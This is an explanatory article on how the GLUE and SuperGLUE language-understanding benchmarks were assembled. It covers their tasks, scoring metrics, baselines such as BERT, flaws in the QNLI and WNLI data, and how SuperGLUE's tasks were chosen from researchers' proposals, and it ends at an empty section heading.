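# How GLUE and SuperGLUE were built: the choice of BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, and what the scores measure

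## What GLUE and SuperGLUE are, and the terms needed to follow them

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and SuperGLUE are two collections of English-language tests for AI systems. Each is a benchmark suite, which is a fixed set of tasks, with data and scoring rules, that researchers use to compare systems. GLUE has nine tasks and SuperGLUE has eight. In one task, the system must decide whether a film review is favourable. In others, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, or whether the answer to a question about a Wikipedia paragraph is yes or no. A system that attempts all the tasks in a suite gets a score for each and an overall score, which determines its place on the leaderboard, the suite's public ranking of systems.

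Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE in April 2018 to encourage models that share what they learn about language across many tasks (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018, *GLUE*). Much the same group, with some members by then at Facebook AI Research, released SuperGLUE in May 2019. They wanted harder tasks because GLUE was running out of headroom, the gap between the best machine score and the human score. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by early July 2019 the best system had passed the estimated score of non-experts on GLUE.

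Research teams get a score in much the same way on both suites. For each task, a team downloads a training set of examples with the right answers (the labels), a smaller development set for choosing between versions of a system, and a test set of questions without labels. The team trains a system on the training set, runs the finished system on the test questions, and uploads the predictions to the suite's website. The server compares the predictions with the test labels and returns a score for each task, along with the macro-average, which is the mean of the task scores.

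A private test set is one whose labels stay on the server. A team could still fit its system to the test without seeing a label, by uploading a hundred variants a day and keeping those that scored best. GLUE therefore allows two uploads a day, and SuperGLUE adds a limit of six a month. SuperGLUE otherwise allows any method and nearly any outside data, as long as the team does not use the unlabelled test questions during development and the system does not pass information from one test example to another. Both suites also include a diagnostic set of hand-written examples that test specific linguistic abilities, such as handling double negation, and do not count toward the main score.

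### Why researchers wanted a suite

In early 2018, most systems for processing whole sentences were built for one task. A group with a sentiment dataset, for example, built a sentiment model and reported its score on that dataset. Wang and colleagues objected that such models struggle on text from other sources, which suggests that they have learned surface regularities of one dataset. In *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018), McCann, Keskar and colleagues went further, arguing that general language models cannot emerge while researchers concentrate on a single metric, dataset and task. Their benchmark, decaNLP, and an earlier toolkit, SentEval, were the main alternatives to GLUE at the time, and GLUE falls somewhere between them.

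*SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) introduced a toolkit for testing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) meant to capture what a sentence means. Many groups were building such embeddings, but each tested them with its own scripts and settings. The datasets were often small, so a minor difference in set-up could change the outcome. The toolkit gave everyone the same set-up. The user supplies a function that turns any sentence into a vector, and for most tasks the toolkit trains a simple classifier on these vectors. For entailment, which involves two sentences with vectors *u* and *v*, the classifier receives only *u*, *v*, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. Because each sentence is turned into a vector separately, the classifier can relate the two sentences using only the information their vectors preserve.

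GLUE drops that restriction. It requires only predictions, so a system may compare two sentences word by word. Wang and colleagues point out that the best systems for translation, question answering and inference all made similar comparisons.

decaNLP, which came out of Salesforce Research in June 2018, is stricter than GLUE in a different way. It has ten tasks, among them translation, summarisation and turning a question into a database query, and it recasts every example as a question, a context and an answer. For translation the context is an English text and the question asks for its German version. One model has to handle all ten tasks with no parts reserved for any of them, and the "decaScore" adds up the ten results on a scale from 0 to 1000. This has a cost, visible in the experiments that McCann and colleagues ran. With the same architecture, joint training on all ten tasks took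 the translation score from 25.5 down to 16.1, although it also raised the score for extracting facts from text from 15.6 to 28.0.

GLUE lets a team keep a separate output layer for each task, or even a separate model. Wang and colleagues consider decaNLP more ambitious than GLUE and "less immediately practical." They also write that it lacks a leaderboard like GLUE's, though McCann and colleagues describe one based on the decaScore. A year later, Wang and colleagues thought GLUE's lack of restrictions had suited the methods that came next.

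### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Those methods use plain text, which is abundant, to make up for the scarcity of labelled examples. In the first step, called pre-training, a model learns to guess words in a large body of text, which needs no human labels. Researchers then adapt the model to a particular task with whatever labelled examples they have.

ELMo, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, was an early example of pre-training. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained a network to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. ELMo turns the network's internal states into a vector for each word in its sentence, so "board" gets a different vector in "room and board" than in a sentence about nailing a board across a window. Researchers fed these vectors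 into models they had already designed for each task, and trained those models while keeping the pre-trained weights frozen.

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of the task-specific design with GPT, which they described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pre-trained a model on more than 7,000 unpublished books and added a small output layer. They then fine-tuned the model, which means they continued to train all of it on the labelled examples of one task. When the task is to judge a pair of sentences, the model takes them as one string with a marker in between.

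*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) kept GPT's fine-tuning but changed the prediction task used in pre-training. GPT predicts each word only from the words before it. BERT, a Google model, learns to recover 15 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, most of them blanked out, using the context on both sides. Pre-training used 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took much less computation, at most an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors for any result in the paper. It also adds few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger BERT has 340 million, and a task with two labels adds only 2,048. Each task still needs its own fine-tuned copy of the model, which GLUE permits and decaNLP rules out. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for GPT.

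### Entailment and the question formats

Four of GLUE's nine tasks and two of SuperGLUE's eight concern entailment, the relation between two texts when the first makes the second true. The first text is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. Researchers also call the task of judging this relation natural language inference (NLI). For example, if a girl is riding on a carousel, the carousel must be moving, so the first statement entails the second. The statement that a man is sitting on a chair contradicts the statement that no man is sitting there. If the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the label is "neutral". Some datasets merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "not entailment".

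One sentence can entail another without being entailed by it. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse does not hold, since the second speaker may have seen hummingbirds flying. The hypothesis must also follow from the premise, regardless of what the reader knows from elsewhere. One SuperGLUE example pairs a report on the death of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, with the hypothesis that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but nothing in the report establishes it, so the correct answer is that the text does not entail the hypothesis.

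The other recurring kind of task is reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a given passage. The questions come in several formats, which can be illustrated with one short passage from BoolQ, a SuperGLUE dataset. The passage is about Barq's, an American root beer that Edward Barq created and the Coca-Cola Company bottles. Only the yes/no question below is in the dataset, and the other three are illustrations.

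- Yes/no: is Barq's root beer a Pepsi product? (No.)
- Multiple choice: which company bottles it, Pepsi or Coca-Cola? (Coca-Cola.)
- Cloze query, a sentence with a word or name removed: "The creator of the drink was ____." (Edward Barq.)
- Span extraction: who created the drink? (The system marks the words "Edward Barq" in the passage.)

Multiple-choice tasks differ in how many options can be correct. COPA, a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects, offers two options, one of which is correct. In MultiRC, any number of the candidate answers may be correct, so the system has to judge each one. ReCoRD uses cloze (fill-in-the-blank) queries, with candidates taken from the names in a news article.

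Span extraction was the popular format at the time, largely because of SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. For each word in the passage, BERT computes one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there. Neither suite includes SQuAD in that form, but GLUE has a simplified version, QNLI, in which the system only decides whether a given sentence contains the answer.

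### From answers to scores

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system gets right. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. In the test set of WNLI, a GLUE task about pronouns, the correct label is "not entailment" for 95 of the 146 examples, so always giving that label scores 65.1 per cent. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues first tried on WNLI did better. The usual reference point for a high score is the human baseline, an estimate of how people score on the same task.

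Accuracy misleads when one label is much commoner than the other, and it has no notion of a partly correct answer. For several tasks the suites therefore use F1, which combines precision (how much of what the system gave is right) with recall (how much of what is right the system gave). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one MultiRC example, a sick friend declines Susan's birthday invitation but comes to the party after all. The question is whether the friend recovered, and three of the five candidate answers are correct. If a system marks two of those three and nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 on this question is 0.8. If it marks all five, precision drops to 0.6, recall rises to 1, and F1 is 0.75.

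Exact match (EM) is the share of questions answered entirely correctly, and both attempts score 0 on it. F1 can be much higher than exact match. Wang and colleagues report that the majority baseline for MultiRC has an F1 of 61.1 and an exact match of 0.3 (both out of 100), so a program that ignores the text can get an F1 that looks respectable while answering almost no question entirely correctly.

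When the answer is a piece of text, F1 is based on the words that the system's answer shares with the correct one. If a system answers "Barq" and the correct answer is "Edward Barq", it has precision 1, recall 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, but it gets no credit under exact match. Two GLUE tasks use correlation coefficients instead. For CoLA, a test of grammaticality, the coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. For STS-B, the coefficient measures how closely the system's ratings of how similar two sentences are follow people's ratings.

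### The tasks in both suites

The table lists all sixteen tasks, including RTE, which belongs to both suites. "Pair" means the input is two sentences or short texts. The training sizes come from the data files distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models.

| Task | Suite | What the system decides | Format | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GLUE | Is the sentence grammatical? | One sentence, two labels | 8,551 |
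| SST-2 | GLUE | Is the film-review sentence positive or negative? | One sentence, two labels | 67,349 |
| MRPC | GLUE | Do two news sentences mean the same? | Pair, two labels | 3,668 |
| QQP | GLUE | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | Pair, two labels | 363,846 |
| STS-B | GLUE | How similar are two sentences? | Pair, a number | 5,749 |
| MNLI | GLUE | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | Pair, three labels | 392,702 |
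| QNLI | GLUE | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | Pair, two labels | 104,743 |
| WNLI | GLUE | Does a sentence entail a version with its pronoun replaced? | Pair, two labels | 635 |
| RTE | Both | Does the first text entail the second? | Pair, two labels | 2,490 |
| CB | SuperGLUE | Does a text entail a clause embedded in it? | Pair, three labels | 250 |
| WiC | SuperGLUE | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | Pair, two labels | 5,428 |
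| WSC | SuperGLUE | Does the pronoun refer to the marked noun? | One text, two labels | 554 |
| COPA | SuperGLUE | Which option is the cause or effect? | Multiple choice, one correct | 400 |
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | Is the answer yes or no? | Passage, yes/no question | 9,427 |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | Which candidate answers are correct? | Passage, multiple choice, any number correct | 27,243 answer options |
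| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | Which name fills the gap? | Passage, cloze query | 100,730 |

Some of these figures differ from those in the two papers. The GLUE paper lists about 7,000 training examples for STS-B, and the SuperGLUE paper lists 6,000 for WiC. Each number is close to the combined size of the training and development sets, so the papers probably counted both. The difference is larger for MultiRC, where the SuperGLUE paper lists 5,100 training items, described in its caption as answers, while the Hugging Face files contain 27,243 labelled answer options. With a little over five options per question, 5,100 appears to be the number of questions.

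## How GLUE was put together from nine existing datasets

Wang and colleagues built GLUE's nine scored tasks from existing datasets. Some went in nearly unchanged, but RTE combines four small datasets from an annual entailment competition, and the team had to convert QNLI and WNLI from quite different tasks.

### Choosing the tasks

GLUE's tasks were chosen mainly for variety. Many of the tasks in SentEval, the earlier toolkit, were closely related to sentiment analysis, and systems had so nearly solved some of the others that a good score on them meant little. GLUE has only one sentiment task, SST-2. The rest of its text comes from news, Wikipedia, Quora, fiction, the linguistics literature and, for MNLI, sources as different as transcribed speech and government reports. MNLI also directly tests how well a system handles unfamiliar sources. Part of its test set comes from the same kinds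 of source as the training data and part from different kinds, and GLUE scores systems on both.

Every input in GLUE is one sentence or a pair, and every output is a label or a number. Wang and colleagues left the design of systems open, partly because of results on SNLI, a large entailment dataset. In April 2018 the best SNLI system that turned each sentence into a separate vector scored 86.3 per cent, while the best one that could compare the two sentences word by word scored 89.3. They left SNLI out of the suite but recommended it as extra training data. The drawback of short inputs is that a task about a whole paragraph has to be reformatted or left out.

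MNLI has more than 600 times as many training examples as WNLI. The rules allowed a separate model for each task, but Wang and colleagues expected separate models to do badly on the small tasks, where a model cannot learn much from the examples alone. They hoped the small tasks would favour models that use what they learn from one task on another.

The private test labels follow the practice of shared tasks, contests at language-processing conferences in which the organisers withhold the answers. The team obtained the test labels for CoLA, QQP and MNLI privately from the datasets' creators. For WNLI, the original challenge's creators supplied new examples derived from fiction books. Wang and colleagues describe no such arrangement for the other five tasks.

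### From SQuAD to QNLI

Wang and colleagues turned SQuAD's span extraction into a sentence-pair task by pairing each question with every sentence in its Wikipedia paragraph. The system has to judge each pair separately.

One example is a SQuAD paragraph in Stanford lecture slides from 2020. The first sentence is about the quarterback Peyton Manning, who led two different teams to multiple Super Bowls. In the second, "he" is also described as the oldest quarterback to have played in a Super Bowl, at 39. The third is about the previous record. If the question is how old Manning was when he set the record, a SQuAD system has to mark "39". The conversion instead pairs the question with each of the three sentences. The correct label is "entailment" for the second sentence and "not entailment" for the other two.

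In QNLI, the system no longer has to find the answer, only to recognise a sentence that contains it. It can't compare the three sentences and pick the best, because each question-sentence pair is a separate test item. It also doesn't see the surrounding text. The second sentence refers to Manning only as "he", so someone who saw it alone could not be sure whom it was about, yet the label is still "entailment". (The word fits loosely here, since a sentence can't make a question true.) The conversion makes the task harder in one respect, because a QNLI sentence may not contain the answer, while a SQuAD system can count on the answer being in the paragraph.

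The sentence with the answer often shares the most words with the question, so a program could often find it just by comparing words. Wang and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs. They measured how similar each sentence was to the question by comparing the averages of their word vectors. They kept every case in which the most similar sentence did not contain the answer, and added an equal number in which the sentence with the answer was the most similar but a wrong one was a close second. A program that always picked the most similar sentence would therefore be wrong in half of the cases.

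### From Winograd schemas to WNLI

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun that refers to a different thing in each. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a collection of such pairs, began as an alternative to the Turing test, as Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues recount in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020). In one schema, a trophy didn't fit into a suitcase because "it" was too large, where "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings in both sentences, so a system needs to know something about objects and containers.

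In the original challenge, a system reads one of these sentences and chooses between the trophy and the suitcase. For WNLI, Wang and colleagues put each candidate in place of the pronoun and asked whether the result follows from the original sentence. The trophy schema gives four items:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large. | The trophy was too large. | Entailment |
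| The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too large. | The suitcase was too large. | Not entailment |
| The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small. | The trophy was too small. | Not entailment |
| The trophy didn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small. | The suitcase was too small. | Entailment |

As with QNLI, the conversion removes the choice between candidates. Suppose a system gives the first hypothesis a 40 per cent chance of following from its premise and the second a 20 per cent chance. If it had to choose between them, it would correctly choose the trophy. In WNLI it answers "not entailment" both times and gets the first one wrong. It also has to identify which pronoun the hypothesis has replaced, because the data doesn't mark it.

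In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested how much the missing choice between candidates matters on SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd data. They trained BERT and its stronger successor RoBERTa on the same sentences in six formats, with 60 runs for each. Letting the model compare candidates instead of judging one alone added 2 to 6 points. Switching from SuperGLUE's baseline format to the most favourable one, which offers a choice and reuses the layer trained to guess missing words, raised accuracy on the development set by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. The benefit of the choice alone may not be general, since it did not appear on WinoGrande, a larger dataset of the same kind.

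Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, converted WNLI's sentence pairs back into pronoun problems. Each hypothesis repeats part of the premise with the pronoun replaced, so they could find the pronoun by comparing the two texts. They treated the other nouns in the sentence as rival candidates and had BERT compute how well each fitted in the pronoun's place. Their system answered "entailment" only if the candidate in the hypothesis fitted best. This alone brought BERT to 65.8 per cent, one test question better than always answering "not entailment". Most of the gain came from further training on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and about 1,300 easier pronoun problems, which raised the score to 74.7 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues believed theirs was the first model to beat the majority baseline. According to *The Defeat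 of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), researchers commonly used WNLI only after this reformulation.

### The diagnostic set

Wang and colleagues could not rule out that a system could do well on some of the nine tasks by superficial means, so they added about 1,100 entailment examples (1,104 in the released file), each tagged with the linguistic abilities it tests. They chose these examples to cover a list of known difficulties, whereas most of the main tasks reflect what people happen to write or ask.

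The tags fall into four broad categories, and an example can have tags from more than one:

- Lexical semantics (368 examples) covers the meanings of words, such as the contrast between "affordable" and "unaffordable".
- Predicate-argument structure (424) covers who does what to whom. That Cape sparrows eat seeds entails that sparrows eat the seeds in any rewording, but not that seeds eat the sparrows.
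- Logic (364) covers words such as "no", "all" and "if". "I have no pet squirrels" entails "I have no happy pet squirrels" but does not entail "I have no pets".
- Knowledge (284) covers facts and common sense. If the news of a minister's departure sends shock waves around the world, people were not expecting it.

The team labelled each pair of sentences twice, once with each sentence as the premise. A system trains on MNLI, which has the same three labels, and is then tested on this set without training on it.

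Because "entailment" is the most common label, Wang and colleagues replace accuracy with R3, which extends the correlation coefficient used for CoLA from two labels to three. If a system gets *c* of *s* examples right, gives label *k* a total of *pₖ* times, and *tₖ* examples truly have that label, then

R3 = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²) × (s² − Σ tₖ²))

The sum in the numerator corresponds to the accuracy expected from guessing without looking at the text, so such guessing scores about 0, and a perfect system scores 1. In a set of 100 examples with roughly the diagnostic set's mix of labels, 42 would be entailment, 35 neutral and 23 contradiction. A system that used the three labels in those proportions and got 60 right would have an R3 of 0.38.

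In entailment data, the wording of hypotheses written by crowdworkers often gives away the label, so a classifier can do much better than chance without the premise. To check the diagnostic set for this fault, Wang and colleagues trained two classifiers on hypotheses alone, one with SNLI and one with MNLI. The classifiers scored 32.7 and 36.4 per cent on the diagnostic set, where random guessing among three labels gives 33.3. This is good evidence that the clues in SNLI and MNLI, which a system trained on MNLI would be likely to pick up, do not help on the diagnostic set. The test cannot exclude clues peculiar to the diagnostic examples, because neither classifier was trained on them.

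The team offered the set as a tool for analysing errors and comparing models, and did not want people to treat it as a benchmark. Different models can be compared within a category, but one model's scores can't be compared across categories. The choice of examples in each category is somewhat arbitrary and one category may contain harder ones, so a model that scores 20 on logic and 14 on knowledge isn't necessarily better at logic.

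### The scores at launch

The baselines predate GPT and BERT. The basic model was a BiLSTM, a network that turned each sentence into a vector by reading it word by word in both directions. Wang and colleagues tried it with and without attention (a mechanism for comparing the words of two sentences), and with pre-trained word vectors from ELMo or CoVe. They trained each variant both with the sentence-reading part shared across all nine tasks and with a separate model for each task. They also tested five existing sentence encoders.

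In the revised paper of February 2019, the best multi-task model scored 70.0 overall and the best set of single-task models scored 66.5. The first version reported 69.0 and 66.2. To keep the comparison fair, the team used the same settings for the single-task models on every task, so a group could have scored higher than 66.5 by tuning each one.

The effect of joint training varied widely by task. In the first version of the paper, training the model with attention and ELMo on all the tasks together raised its score from 50.4 to 61.2 on RTE and from 61.1 to 81.7 on QNLI, but lowered it from 35.0 to 18.9 on CoLA, the grammar task. RTE is a small dataset with much the same task as the huge MNLI, whereas nothing else in the suite resembles CoLA.

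Liu, He and colleagues (2019) saw a similar pattern in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* when they added joint training to BERT. Their system, MT-DNN, raised the RTE score from 70.1 to 81.4, while the score on the matched part of MNLI stayed at 86.7. Without a final round of fine-tuning on CoLA alone, it scored slightly lower than BERT on that task. Shared knowledge did help on the small tasks, as Wang and colleagues had hoped, but its main source was pre-training rather than other GLUE tasks. BERT had already far outscored the launch baselines using a separate copy for each task, and those copies shared only what came from pre-training.

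Pre-training did not remove the need for labelled examples. When Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task in *Human vs. Muppet*, its overall score dropped from 80.5 to 68.5.

The best launch baseline on the diagnostic set, a single-task model, had an R3 of 28 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), against about 80 for expert annotators. If a system uses the labels in the right proportions, an R3 of 28 means it labels about 53 per cent of the examples correctly. Joint training improved most models' scores on the main tasks but nearly always lowered them on this set, perhaps because the other tasks interfered with what the model learned from MNLI.

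The tags gave some idea of what was going wrong. Most models did fairly well on sentences with "all" or "every", where noticing the word is often enough. The plain BiLSTM scored 4 on double negation, and the same model with ELMo scored 42. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from pre-training that phrases like "not bad" and "okay" appear in similar contexts. Models with attention tended to do badly on cases like the pet squirrels. They had learned to treat replacing a specific term with a more general one as a sign of entailment, but "no" reverses the direction of entailment.

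No model beat the majority baseline on WNLI. In the first version of the GLUE paper, nine of the seventeen models scored exactly 65.1, presumably because they answered "not entailment" every time.

### Two faults in the data

In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues note that they replaced the first release of QNLI because teams could solve it as an easier task than the one described. The old version expired on 30 January 2019. The footnote does not name the easier task, but the results of Liu and colleagues suggest it was probably ranking. Their model compared the candidate sentences for a question and put the one with the answer on top. If the data contains both the right sentence and its closest rival, the model only has to pick the likelier of the two.

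On the development set of the first release, ranking raised a BERT-based model's score from 90.5 to 96.1, and MT-DNN, which added joint training, reached 97.4. On the second release, MT-DNN scored 92.9 and BERT 92.4, so MT-DNN's lead over the original BERT score fell from almost seven points to half a point. Liu and colleagues presented the ranking result as a lesson in how to formulate a problem, and they mention no GLUE rule against the method. SuperGLUE later banned passing information between test examples, which would seem to cover it.

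The new QNLI data didn't end the practice of ranking candidate answers against one another. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes recent leaderboard entries that did this with candidates taken from the training set. The RoBERTa team did the same for its own entry, but used ordinary classification to compare its model with BERT on the development set. QNLI scores on the 2019 leaderboard therefore need some care, because a system may have scored high by choosing between sentences. The change of data also affected scores slightly by itself. Nangia and Bowman report that the larger BERT gained 1.6 points on the new test set.

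WNLI's development set is flawed because a model that had memorised the training examples would do worse on it than one that had learned nothing. In the sentence "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", "he" is Jim. If "comforted" replaces "yelled at", "he" becomes Kevin. Both sentences are paired with the hypothesis "Jim was so upset", which follows only from the first. If one of these items is in the training set and the other is in the development set, a model that remembers the hypothesis and its label gets the development item wrong. The same happens when the two items share a premise but replace the pronoun with different candidates.

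The likely cause is how the data was split. The first version of the GLUE paper lists 706 training examples for WNLI and no development set. The released files have 635 training examples and 71 development examples, which add up to 706. Splitting the 706 examples at random would separate many that belong together.

As a result, two of the multi-task baselines scored 9.9 per cent on the WNLI development set, or 7 right out of 71. That is too low to be the result of guessing, which would get about half right. Most of the single-task models and sentence encoders scored 56.3 per cent or close to it, apparently because they gave the same answer throughout. A team that used these scores to choose between versions of its system, as development sets are meant to be used, would have tended to pick the version that had learned least from the training data.

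Many researchers gave up on WNLI. GLUE's own website acknowledged problems with the task's construction, and Devlin and colleagues submitted the majority label for every WNLI question when they entered BERT. Nangia and Bowman argued that systems' failures on the task showed a real weakness in models with few examples to learn from, rather than a broken task, because the source sentences were designed to contain no statistical clues and people did very well on the test set. They seem to be right about the test set, and the later success of Kocijan and colleagues supports them. But the development set was defective, and this has given the whole task a bad reputation. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025), which uses GLUE to compare training methods, still describes leaving WNLI out as standard, on the grounds that the development examples are slightly altered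 training examples with the opposite labels.

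## How SuperGLUE's tasks were selected from about thirty proposals

Two of SuperGLUE's eight tasks, RTE and the Winograd schemas, come from GLUE. To find the other six, Wang and colleagues publicly asked language-processing researchers for proposals and received about 30. Bowman, a member of the team, later put the number at 30 to 40 in *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* (2020).

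The team first narrowed the proposals using six written criteria. It then compared BERT's scores with human scores on the remaining tasks and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training.

### The six criteria

- Substance: the task tests whether a system can understand and reason about English text.
- Difficulty: the best current systems can't do it, but most college-educated English speakers can. This rules out medical notes and scientific papers, which require specialist knowledge.
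- Automatic scoring: a program can score the answers, and its scores agree well with human judgement. Some tasks that involve writing text fail here, because the usual automatic measures (BLEU for translations, ROUGE for summaries) mostly count words and phrases shared with a model answer.
- Existing public data: the training data is already public. Wang and colleagues saw a newly created dataset as a risk.
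- Simple format: the input and output are simple enough that teams have no reason to design a complicated model for one task.
- Licence: researchers may use the data and pass it on.

The team preferred tasks with a simple format but did not strictly require one. The team also preferred tasks for which it had, or could create, a test set with private labels.

The team struggled to find tasks that were both difficult and simple in format. In early trials, BERT already did well on most existing tasks about a single sentence or a pair, the only inputs GLUE allows. This is probably because BERT's pre-training uses pairs of text segments, so it is trained on the format before it is given any labelled examples. SuperGLUE therefore also accepts whole paragraphs and questions with several candidate answers. In the published reviews from NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, one reviewer considered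 this a drawback because GLUE's uniform format had attracted some of its users, but thought it was probably inevitable with harder problems.

Many proposals failed because of their licence, a complex format or too little headroom. QuAC and STREUSLE both failed on format. QuAC is a set of conversations in which one person asks another about a text. In STREUSLE, a system has to find multi-word expressions, such as "give up", and label words with broad categories of meaning. The format criterion was not clear-cut, since the accepted tasks also needed several different set-ups.

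### The BERT baselines

For the scores in the paper, Wang and colleagues used the larger version of BERT. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each task and added as little as possible on top.

For BoolQ, CB and RTE, a small classifier added to BERT chooses the label. WiC works the same way, except that the classifier also gets BERT's vector for the word in question. For COPA, the model scores each option together with the premise and chooses the one with the higher score. For ReCoRD, it similarly gives each candidate name a probability. For MultiRC, the classifier accepts or rejects each candidate answer separately. For WSC, the classifier uses BERT's vectors for the pronoun and the noun phrase to decide whether the two refer to the same thing.

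The team also reported a stronger baseline, BERT++, which adds a round of training on a larger, related dataset before fine-tuning. That dataset is MNLI for CB, which has very few training examples, and also for RTE and BoolQ. For COPA, it is SWAG, a large multiple-choice dataset that tests common sense. The other four tasks have no extra round, so BERT++ reuses the BERT results for them.

The extra training raised the score by 7.9 points on CB (averaging its two measures), 7.4 on RTE, 3.2 on COPA and 1.6 on BoolQ. The paper's text instead reports gains of 2 to 5 points for the three MNLI tasks and 8 for COPA, which do not match its results table. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier version.

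The larger BERT was probably also used for the screening, but Bowman's slides mention "BERT-base baselines", and BERT-base is the smaller model. This could easily be a slip for "BERT-based", the word in the paper. If it isn't, some proposals were screened with a weaker model than the published baseline.

### Where the line fell

The table shows human and BERT scores on the tasks for which Wang and colleagues published both. Most of the human scores come from crowdworkers, and some come from earlier research. All scores, including the correlations for Empathetic Reactions, are on a scale of 100. For tasks with two measures, the table shows their average. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

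| Task | Outcome | People | BERT | Gap to BERT | Gap to BERT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Reactions, distress | Rejected | 35 | 55 | −20 | – |
| PAWS-Wiki | Rejected | 84 | 91.9 | −7.9 | – |
| Quora Insincere Questions | Rejected | 66.7 | 67.2 | −0.5 | – |
| Empathetic Reactions, empathy | Rejected | 45 | 45 | 0 | – |
| GAP | Rejected | 94.9 | 91.0 | 3.9 | – |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | Rejected | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | – |
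| Query Well-Formedness | Rejected | 88.4 | 82.3 | 6.1 | – |
| WiC | Kept | 80.0 | 69.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | Kept | 89.0 | 77.4 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| CB | Kept | 97.4 | 79.7 | 17.7 | 9.8 |
| MultiRC | Kept | 66.9 | 47.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| ReCoRD | Kept | 91.5 | 71.7 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| RTE | Kept | 93.6 | 71.6 | 22.0 | 14.6 |
| COPA | Kept | 100.0 | 70.6 | 29.4 | 26.2 |
| WSC | Kept | 100.0 | 64.3 | 35.7 | 35.7 |

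Wang and colleagues do not state a threshold. The largest gap among the rejected tasks is 6.1 points and the smallest among the kept ones is 9.8, so the cut-off was presumably between about 6 and 10. In one version of their appendix, they call the 6.1-point gap for Query Well-Formedness "too small a margin". In another, apparently later, they say only that the gap was "smaller than we were willing to tolerate".

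The 9.8-point gap is between human and BERT++ scores on CB, but the rejected tasks were tested only with plain BERT. If plain BERT is used for every task, the smallest gap among the kept tasks is 10.5 points, on WiC, and the two groups are slightly further apart.

The gaps between human and BERT++ scores are also imprecise. The human score for BoolQ comes from a sample of 100 questions, so chance could easily shift it by 6 points in either direction. BoolQ's true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 16 points, a range that includes the gap that led the team to reject Query Well-Formedness. A point of F1 on one task is also not equivalent to a point of accuracy on another, so any single threshold is rather rough.

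### Why the rejected tasks failed

In PAWS-Wiki, a system has to decide whether two sentences that share nearly all their words mean the same thing. In one pair, a ship in French service meets British frigates in the first sentence, and a ship in British service meets French frigates in the second. Anyone who reads carefully can see the difference, so the crowdworkers' score of 84 per cent probably reflects inattention more than inability. Wang and colleagues call their human baselines conservative and note that the scores depend on clear instructions and on how engaged the workers were. But BERT scored 91.9 per cent, which left little room for improvement on PAWS-Wiki even if people could score perfectly.

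Two other tasks depend on judgements on which people differ. Quora Insincere Questions involves judging whether someone who posted a question wanted an answer or was making a point. Empathetic Reactions involves rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much empathy and distress a person felt when writing about a news story. The crowdworkers' distress ratings correlated with the recorded ones at only 0.35, compared with 0.55 for BERT's. BERT had trained on examples of these ratings and could learn their patterns, so its higher score is weak evidence that it understood the messages better than people did.

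GAP became easier when the team simplified it. It consists of Wikipedia passages in which a gendered pronoun is ambiguous. One reports that Susan Mtegha pushed Collette Lochore at a beauty pageant, claiming that her rival was in "her space". In the original task, a system has to find the names that the pronoun might refer to before choosing between them. The team's version supplies two names, and the system chooses one or neither. BERT scored 91.0 on this version, only 3.9 points below people. The full task might have had enough headroom but would have done worse on the format criterion.

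The team also worked with the creators of Ultra-Fine Entity Typing to simplify that task into a yes/no question about whether a tag such as "nation" applies to a marked word or phrase. The incorrect tags were ones that earlier annotators had considered but not confirmed. Many of these must have almost fit, which would help explain why people scored only 60.2.

Wang and colleagues also rejected Discovering Ongoing Conversations, in which a system decides whether the second of two snippets from plays continues the first. The correct answer is "no" for 90 per cent of the pairs. BERT had an F1 of 51.9 on this version and 88.4 on one with equal numbers of both answers. The decision rested partly on the team's impression that the short snippets and old English made the task hard for people, for which they give no human score.

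### The two tasks from GLUE

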